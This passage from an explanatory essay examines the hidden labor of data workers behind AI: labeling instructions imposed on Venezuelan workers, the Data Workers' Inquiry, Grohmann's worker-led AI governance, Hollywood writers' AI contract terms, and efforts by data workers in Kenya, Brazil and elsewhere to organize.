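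The 160 million figure is safer to read as a rough estimate of the number of people doing online task work in general. Gray has explained that nobody has a much better figure because labor surveys ask about jobs and professions, which people who tag images may not think they have, and because no global statistics office counts workers across borders.

### Miceli on who decides what the data show

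Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist based in Berlin, studies how relations at work shape data. In *The Data Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) analyzed 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed 55 people, including 31 Venezuelans on platforms and 10 employees of an Argentine outsourcing firm. *Dispositif* is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network of rules, habits and objects that makes some things count as true. An example of how such a network operates is a task in which workers labeled faces by race for a face-recognition system.

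The client wrote the list of permitted answers: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, and Ambiguous. Miceli and Posada connect these categories with American ideas of race and legally protected groups, and the categories made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. Suppose a Venezuelan worker sees a man she would call *moreno*, or brown-skinned, whose ancestors were African, European and Indigenous. The list has no label for him as she sees him, and the platform does not let her add one. The instructions reserve "Ambiguous" for cases where she cannot identify a race at all.

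Software then checks her answers. It may show her the same picture later to see whether she gives the same answer, or compare her answer with an existing label. Miceli and Posada conclude from interviews and earlier research on Mechanical Turk that the software may also compare her answer with other workers' answers and treat the most common one as correct. These checks measure agreement and consistency, so they cannot show that the list itself was poor.

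If a worker's score falls, the platform can ban her. She then loses any earnings below the withdrawal minimum, which was between 5 and 12 dollars. A ban was a serious threat to Venezuelan data workers, who earned about 20 dollars a week on average when, by their account, the national minimum wage was about a dollar a month. Workers wrote one another guides in Spanish on how to give the answers clients wanted, so the finished dataset recorded the client's categories as if they were facts about the faces.

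Clients have good reasons to want uniform answers. A worker named Cecilia learned in training that if she labeled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving vehicle might respond to it wrongly. But uniform instructions also spread the client's oversights. One set covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not people lying there, such as those sleeping on the street, and had to be updated.

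Miceli and Posada recommend better pay, more information about what the data are for, and a way for workers to question instructions. They appeal partly to clients' self-interest. The eight AI practitioners they interviewed agreed that platforms were cheaper but outsourcing firms delivered better data, partly because the firms' teams stayed together. That is a small group, and a client who is satisfied with cheap data would have little reason to change.

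Grohmann cites this research, but it complicates his *Mona Lisa* example, in which the worker picks the tag. On the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, the client had usually already decided which answers were possible, so tracing a bias means reading the instructions before blaming the worker.

### From better data to organizing

Miceli later put less weight on persuading clients. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Williams, Miceli and Gebru argue that AI ethics should center on supporting workers who organize across borders. Adrienne Williams had been an Amazon delivery driver, and Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team before founding the Distributed AI Research Institute. The three argue that companies spread harmful systems quickly because labor is cheap, so workers with the power to refuse bad conditions would slow that spread. Abungu and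 colleagues similarly expect higher labeling costs to slow advanced AI, but Williams, Miceli and Gebru make workers' power the main aim.

They ask researchers to plan studies with workers and to publish results that workers can use. They also want well-paid engineers to support the people who label data, arguing that companies are more reluctant to lose engineers. Their main example partly undercuts this argument, because it shows that a company may fire highly paid allies too. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers at Amazon's headquarters, helped to organize thousands of employees over climate change. Amazon fired them hours after a colleague invited office staff to hear warehouse workers speak about the pandemic. The American labor board found the firings illegal, and Amazon later settled.

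The Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli helped to create, tries to put the essay's advice into practice. It uses workers' inquiry, a form of research in which workers choose the questions and investigate their own workplaces. The idea goes back to Karl Marx's 100-question survey of French workers in 1880. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, explains that each worker receives training, an adviser and a budget, then interviews or surveys colleagues and chooses how to present the results. Lawyers check the work before publication, and workers can stay anonymous.

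Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers from ten countries produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and reports. The project paid each worker 35 euros an hour for 50 to 70 hours. That rate was roughly twenty times what Viana Braz and colleagues found Brazilians earning on Microworkers.

The workers reported unpaid labor, insecurity, psychological harm and violence against women. In Kenya, Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator at Sama, interviewed migrant women who depended on the firm for their visas. She learned that some dismissed workers were stranded in Nairobi, and the project helped set up a fund that paid for 11 women's passports and tickets home. In Germany, three moderators of Facebook and Instagram posts made a podcast, with their voices disguised, in which they complained that their own trade union had given them no legal protection. Alexis Chávez reports on the Data Workers'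 Inquiry website that Mechanical Turk's gift cards, which Grohmann and Araújo had also noted, make workers more dependent, especially in countries with unstable finances.

These accounts cannot show how common the problems are. The project recruited people who already took part in organizing, and the organizers openly hope the research will lead to action. But the recruits know whom to ask, and their colleagues may tell them things they would not tell a visiting academic.

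### What is distinctive in Grohmann

| | Why the work goes unseen | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Suri | Customers credit software with work that people do | Interviews and surveys in the United States and India | Portable ratings and benefits |
| Casilli | Companies hide workers and treat users' labor as leisure | Fieldwork with paid workers in over 30 countries; theory for unpaid users | Ethical standards for the whole production process |
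| Miceli and colleagues | Instructions, confidentiality rules and dependence keep workers quiet | Task instructions, interviews and workers' own research | Worker organizing and a say over the data |
| Grohmann | Subcontracting hides workers, and theories from rich countries misdescribe them | Interviews and online observation, mainly in Brazil | Organizing and technology that workers govern |

Grohmann wants Latin America to supply theories as well as people to interview. He gives the example of Álvaro Vieira Pinto, a Brazilian philosopher who wrote more than 700 pages on the concept of technology, starting from Brazil's inequalities. No one has translated the work into English, and few people outside Brazil know it. Miceli and Posada both come from Latin America, but they built their study of the region's data workers on Foucault. Their account shows very well how a worker depends on a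 client. Dependency theory adds the question of how the worker's country depends on others, a question that instructions and interviews alone cannot answer.

His use of the history of informal work is more original. Gray and Suri also discuss the past, including piecework and earlier outsourcing, but mainly to show how employers avoided the protections that came with regular jobs. Conversations with researchers from China, India and South Africa strengthened Grohmann's doubts about the "gig economy", and he starts from the many workers who never had such protections. Reform therefore has a different task, because these workers have no lost security to recover. Gray and Suri's proposals could still apply, though. Healthcare that does not depend on an employer might suit informal workers particularly well, if their governments could pay for it.

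Grohmann also gives more weight than the others to technology that workers build or govern themselves, the basis of what he calls digital solidarity economies. He places it in a Latin American tradition that includes Brazil's free-software movement and Cybersyn, a computer network for managing factories in Chile in the early 1970s. But Cybersyn was a government project, so it is better evidence that the region could invent its own technology than that workers could control it.

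## What he proposes: labor rights, organizing and worker-led governance

Grohmann advocates worker-led AI governance. In his keynote talk *From Hollywood to KatIA* (Grohmann, 2025), he defines it as workers' collective ability to shape how AI is used and managed at work, or to reject it. Workers can exercise it through unions, cooperatives, looser collectives and social movements.

Workers' influence depends on their power, which Grohmann divides into discursive, economic and institutional. Roughly, discursive power is the ability to change how people talk about an issue, as when voice actors persuade the public that a cloned voice takes something from a person. Workers have economic power if losing them would be costly for an employer. Institutional power comes from laws, contracts and recognized bodies that an employer has to deal with.

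Grohmann can call governance a "fake word" and still propose worker-led governance because he is rejecting the picture of equal partners around a table. In *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*, he had already explained that workers who try to govern a platform take part in a struggle over its rules, by bargaining, pressing for new policies or forming cooperatives. This does not give them control of the platform. A screenwriter can therefore help to govern AI without owning a model or having any say in how OpenAI trains one.

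The keynote defines governing as an ability to shape AI. This definition is stricter and more useful than one that counts struggle alone, because it requires workers to affect what employers do. If struggle were enough, a protest that changed nothing would count as governing.

### Why workers might have a claim

The definition does not explain why workers should have this ability. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a chapter written for an Oxford handbook, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) examined 25 collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020 and found that workers argued on three grounds.

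The first ground is subjection, which means that the system harms the workers themselves. Delivery drivers in China showed that their apps directed them the wrong way down one-way streets so they would arrive on time, and food delivery drivers in the country held 45 recorded strikes in 2019. Another ground is workers' control over the product of their labor. Thousands of Google employees demanded that the company drop Project Maven, a Pentagon program to improve the targeting of drone strikes, because they did not want their work used that way. The last ground is close knowledge of the system. In 1986, a group that included 14 AT&T employees warned President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defense would contain too many errors to be used responsibly.

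Nedzhvetskaya and Tan separate "designers", such as programmers, from "trainers", who include data workers and people whose work an algorithm controls. Trainers more often than designers base their claims on their own subjection to the technology. Mechanical Turk workers relied only on this argument when they wrote to Jeff Bezos in 2014 about low pay and representation.

All three grounds can apply to data workers. Automatic checks can cost them their accounts, their labels go into the product, and the Venezuelans who noticed naked people in pictures of homes knew the data closely. But subcontracting weakens two of the grounds. A woman who doesn't know whether her labels will train a car or a drone can hardly object to the use, and she sees the pictures but not the finished system. Subcontracting weakens subjection less, because she can tell that a platform has withheld her pay without knowing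 the client's name. Subjection also gives a say to many people besides workers, such as job applicants whom a hiring program rejects.

Even when workers make a good claim, managers may still be the ones who decide. In Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's account, someone identifies a harm, managers decide whether to recognize it, and a response follows. Workers tend to act collectively when managers dismiss the problem. The 25 cases come from an archive that relies heavily on English-language news, and more than half of all the actions in it took place at seven American corporations, so they are better evidence of how some workers argue their claims than of how often workers succeed.

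### Ratings and shared records

Grohmann pursues several ways to give workers more power, and public ratings are the most modest. An older University of Cambridge biography lists him as principal investigator for Fairwork in Brazil. Fairwork scores platforms out of ten, with two points for each of five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The representation score connects the ratings to organizing, since a platform loses points if it refuses to deal with workers collectively.

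Fairwork's work on Sama is a typical example of what ratings can do. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) recall in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that Fairwork found "a broader culture of fear" at the company. Sama's managers engaged with the findings and promised improvements, but Pidoux and colleagues take the continuing lawsuits and protests as signs that the problems persist.

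Workers can also gather evidence themselves. Grohmann co-wrote a proposal with nine others for "worker data collectives", in which workers pool records of their pay, hours, ratings and treatment. Suppose 200 Appen workers log their own hours, and Appen's count is lower in 60 cases and higher in none. Honest mistakes would go in both directions, so the workers would have a much better case than Daiana had alone when Appen disputed her hours.

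Hsieh, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability*, planned a one-day workshop on how to design such collectives. They mention FairFare, a tool that uncovers the commission ride-hailing platforms take, and list microtask platforms among the places where a collective might work. They leave open whose interests should come first and how to give researchers and lawmakers useful aggregate data without sharing records that would expose individuals. Data workers also risk breaking a confidentiality agreement just by keeping a log of their tasks.

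The proposal does not report a trial, but data workers have used something similar. Turkopticon, which two researchers started in 2009, lets people on Amazon Mechanical Turk review the clients who post tasks. Workers first used it to share information, then later took over its leadership and began to campaign for changes at Amazon.

### What Hollywood's writers won

Bargaining has produced firmer results. Hollywood's screenwriters ended a strike of nearly five months in 2023 with a contract that limits how studios may use AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, says in its guide *Artificial Intelligence* that a company cannot require a writer to use software such as ChatGPT, though a writer may choose to use it if the company agrees. The company must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer.

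The contract also protects pay by counting a writer hired to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay as its first writer. Otherwise, a studio could generate a rough screenplay with AI and pay the writer only the rewrite rate, which is lower than the rate for an original script.

Salvaggio (2023), in *What the WGA Contract Tells Us About Workers Navigating AI*, reads the contract's terms as four principles: authority, agency, disclosure and consent. "Consent" overstates what the union won on AI training, since it only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids companies from using writers' work to train models.

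The next contract gives writers no veto over licensing scripts for AI training. Members ratified it in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, as the WGA (2026) announced, and it runs until May 2030. It keeps the 2023 protections and requires companies to notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then request a discussion, including about payment for writers, according to the WGA's summary. The union also had other priorities in 2026, above all its strained health fund. Hollywood's directors sought somewhat more. The deal that their union, the DGA (2026), put to a members' vote in June establishes the director's control over AI-generated footage.

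The writers' contract is a good example of governing in Grohmann's sense. Studios still decide whether to buy AI systems, but writers have narrowed what studios can do with them. The writers could stop production, and they had a union that the studios were used to bargaining with.

Brazilian voice actors have less of both kinds of power. Grohmann points out that American actors are negotiating payment for AI versions of their voices in up to 12 languages. If a studio can buy an American star's voice in Portuguese, it has less reason to hire a Brazilian to dub the part. A good deal for American actors could therefore hurt Brazilian ones. This is one reason he calls for solidarity across borders and doubts that national rules will be enough.

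The voice actors nonetheless seek legal protection. DigiLabour, the Brazilian voice actors' association Dublar and the movement Dublagem Viva ("Living Dubbing") launched a campaign for AI regulation that respects workers and cultural identities. Their film features two familiar Brazilian voices, Cecília Lemes and Carlos Campanile, and four voice actors' associations from around the world took part, according to the announcement, *Video Campaign*. The campaign is an attempt to use discursive power to gain institutional power. Progress has been slow, and *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reports that a congressional council was still discussing Brazil's AI bill in August, including whether journalists and other content producers should be paid when AI tools use their material.

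Grohmann and Helena Wright have built a tracker of such efforts in the arts, culture and media. Grohmann writes in *Tracker, AI & Worker Mobilization in Arts, Culture and Media* that at its launch it covered 107 unions, associations, collectives and coalitions in more than 25 countries, including screenwriters in India and musicians in South Korea. The tracker counts organizations that have mobilized over AI through strikes, protests or campaigns, whether or not they won anything. *Mapping worker-led AI governance in the global cultural industries* (2026), an article in *Media, Culture & Society*, puts the number of cultural workers' organizations that mobilized between 2022 and early 2026 in the hundreds. Both counts support the view that resistance extends well beyond Hollywood.

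### Technology that workers run

Grohmann wants workers to do more than limit other people's technology. He proposes "digital solidarity economies", in which existing cooperatives and similar groups would gain digital tools and the digital economy itself would rest more on cooperation and democratic control. He prefers the term to "platform cooperativism" because many Latin American groups are not formal cooperatives and do not build platforms.

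His main example is Brazil's Homeless Workers' Movement, which campaigns for housing. The movement set up a technology section in 2018, after the far right won the presidency with a campaign that dominated the internet. Programmers unhappy at large companies joined, and the section now teaches people on the outskirts of São Paulo to code without a computer. It also runs Contrate Quem Luta ("Hire Those Who Struggle"), through which customers hire the movement's activists as builders and cleaners. In *Sovereignty*, Grohmann says the activists also popularize the movement when they clean someone's house.

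The movement calls its aim "popular digital sovereignty", meaning that communities control technology and infrastructure themselves, whether with the state's help, without it or in opposition to the state. Grohmann presents this as an answer to companies that sell sovereignty to governments, though running a service for hiring cleaners is very different from running a cloud data center.

Cooperatives could reduce their costs by sharing an app. CoopCycle is a federation of European delivery cooperatives, in cities such as Barcelona and Bordeaux, that use the same app. If an app cost 120,000 euros a year to maintain, a single cooperative with 20 riders would have to pay 6,000 euros per rider, while 30 cooperatives of that size sharing the app would pay 200 euros per rider. For the same reason, Grohmann thinks it is a mistake for every city to build its own app or AI.

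He is testing these ideas with six Brazilian and Argentine collectives in technology and delivery. They include the Homeless Workers' Movement's technology section, the feminist technology group MariaLab, the delivery collective Señoritas Courier and FACTTIC, a federation of Argentine technology cooperatives. One result is a campaign that encourages universities to hire Latin American technology cooperatives for research projects. The campaign addresses a practical weakness of such groups, which is their need for paying customers.

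Some public projects have failed. Grohmann says Brazilian policymakers often reduced the idea to a municipal app and hired a local software company to build it, without guaranteeing anyone control over it. He regards these failures as part of a learning process and points to Araraquara, a city in São Paulo state that has since updated its policies. He calls worker-run projects "prototypes of struggles" and objects when academics and journalists judge them as finished products.

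He has a point about timing, because a small cooperative has no investors to cover years of losses, as many start-ups do, and judging it early may show little except that it was short of money. Even a project that closes can leave behind software or people who know how to run the next one. But a courier who joins a cooperative needs an income now, and a city that pays for an app could have spent the money elsewhere. Treating every failure as learning would also leave no way to show that the approach doesn't work.

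If Grohmann is right that municipal apps failed because workers did not control them and each city worked alone, then projects that workers run on shared infrastructure should last longer and pay better. That would be a better test, and researchers could run it after a few years without treating the projects as start-ups. They would also need to check whether members still make the decisions, since a cooperative could survive by becoming an ordinary company.

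### Can data workers do the same?

Most of this evidence comes from occupations other than data work. For the keynote, Grohmann drew on screenwriters, voice actors and technology cooperatives. The six collectives in his project work in technology and delivery. Data workers would need the same kinds of power in much worse conditions.

Data workers are in a weak position even in the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for time when no tasks were available. Three unpaid hours of waiting a week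 would cut the median worker's real wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would cut it to about $11.75.

The survey suggests that living in a rich country does not by itself give data workers much bargaining power, though it is small and the organizations behind it campaign for these workers. The workers are employed through a network of contractors and fear that speaking out would break their confidentiality agreements. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want companies to respect their right to organize and bargain without that fear.

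African workers face harsher versions of the same obstacles. Pidoux and colleagues did their research with the African Content Moderators Union, whose officers helped write the questions and the article. They identified 17 firms that have operated across 43 African countries, then surveyed 81 workers, mostly moderators and almost all in Kenya. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 52 reported fear of reprisal and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements. Fifteen workers, 14 of them at Sama, had contracts of under three months. An employer can remove an organizer on such a contract by declining to renew it.

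Most of the respondents had already left their jobs, so the survey may overrepresent people with grievances. But the careers of the union's own officers show how subcontracting works against them. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi and Sonia Kgomo moderated Facebook posts at Sama and lost their jobs when the project moved to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. They attribute this to their advocacy. Even without such a motive, a client may move its business to another supplier after a union wins a raise. Hollywood's writers bargain with the studios that use their scripts, but data workers would need some way to make demands of Meta or OpenAI. African moderators have attempted this by suing Meta over its subcontractors.

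The law matters more for workers who are easy to replace. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *No Simple Fix*, studied reported cases of AI harming workers between 2008 and 2023. Workers with expertise or a strong position in the labor market were more likely to get the harm fixed, while others had to turn to courts or regulators. By that logic, the doctors and lawyers who now train AI systems might bargain fairly well, but the women who label supermarket products would still need legal protection.

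In Germany, for example, employees have a legal right to elect a works council, which the employer must consult, and workers at TikTok, Majorel and Telus have done so. But a Brazilian who rates adverts for Telus from home has no vote in a German works council.

Data workers are organizing in several countries. Kenyan labelers founded the Data Labelers Association with advice from the lawyer Mercy Mutemi and supporters in Germany, according to the founders' account for the Data Workers' Inquiry. *Data Work*, a review by the Berlin nonprofit SUPERRR, names the data worker Joan Kinyua as one of the founders. The newsletter AI for Social Impact reports that content moderators from nine countries formed a global union alliance in 2025, and that workers at Covalen, a Meta contractor in Dublin, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay.

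The newest effort is Data Workers United, which brings together data workers from countries including Brazil, Argentina and Kenya with Superrr and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Miceli is research lead. More than a hundred people attended its first online meeting in late November 2026, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data workers behind AI join forces"; Dachwitz, 2026). When one participant asked how to organize where no community exists yet, a Venezuelan colleague advised starting by talking to others and collecting information, much as the workers in Grohmann's Facebook groups already did.

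Over the next two years, the organizers plan to build a network, offer training and support labor disputes, and they hope to hold a world congress in the fall of 2027. They do not yet have an employer to bargain with or members' dues to fund their work. Their money comes from a philanthropic organization in the network of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife, Pam.
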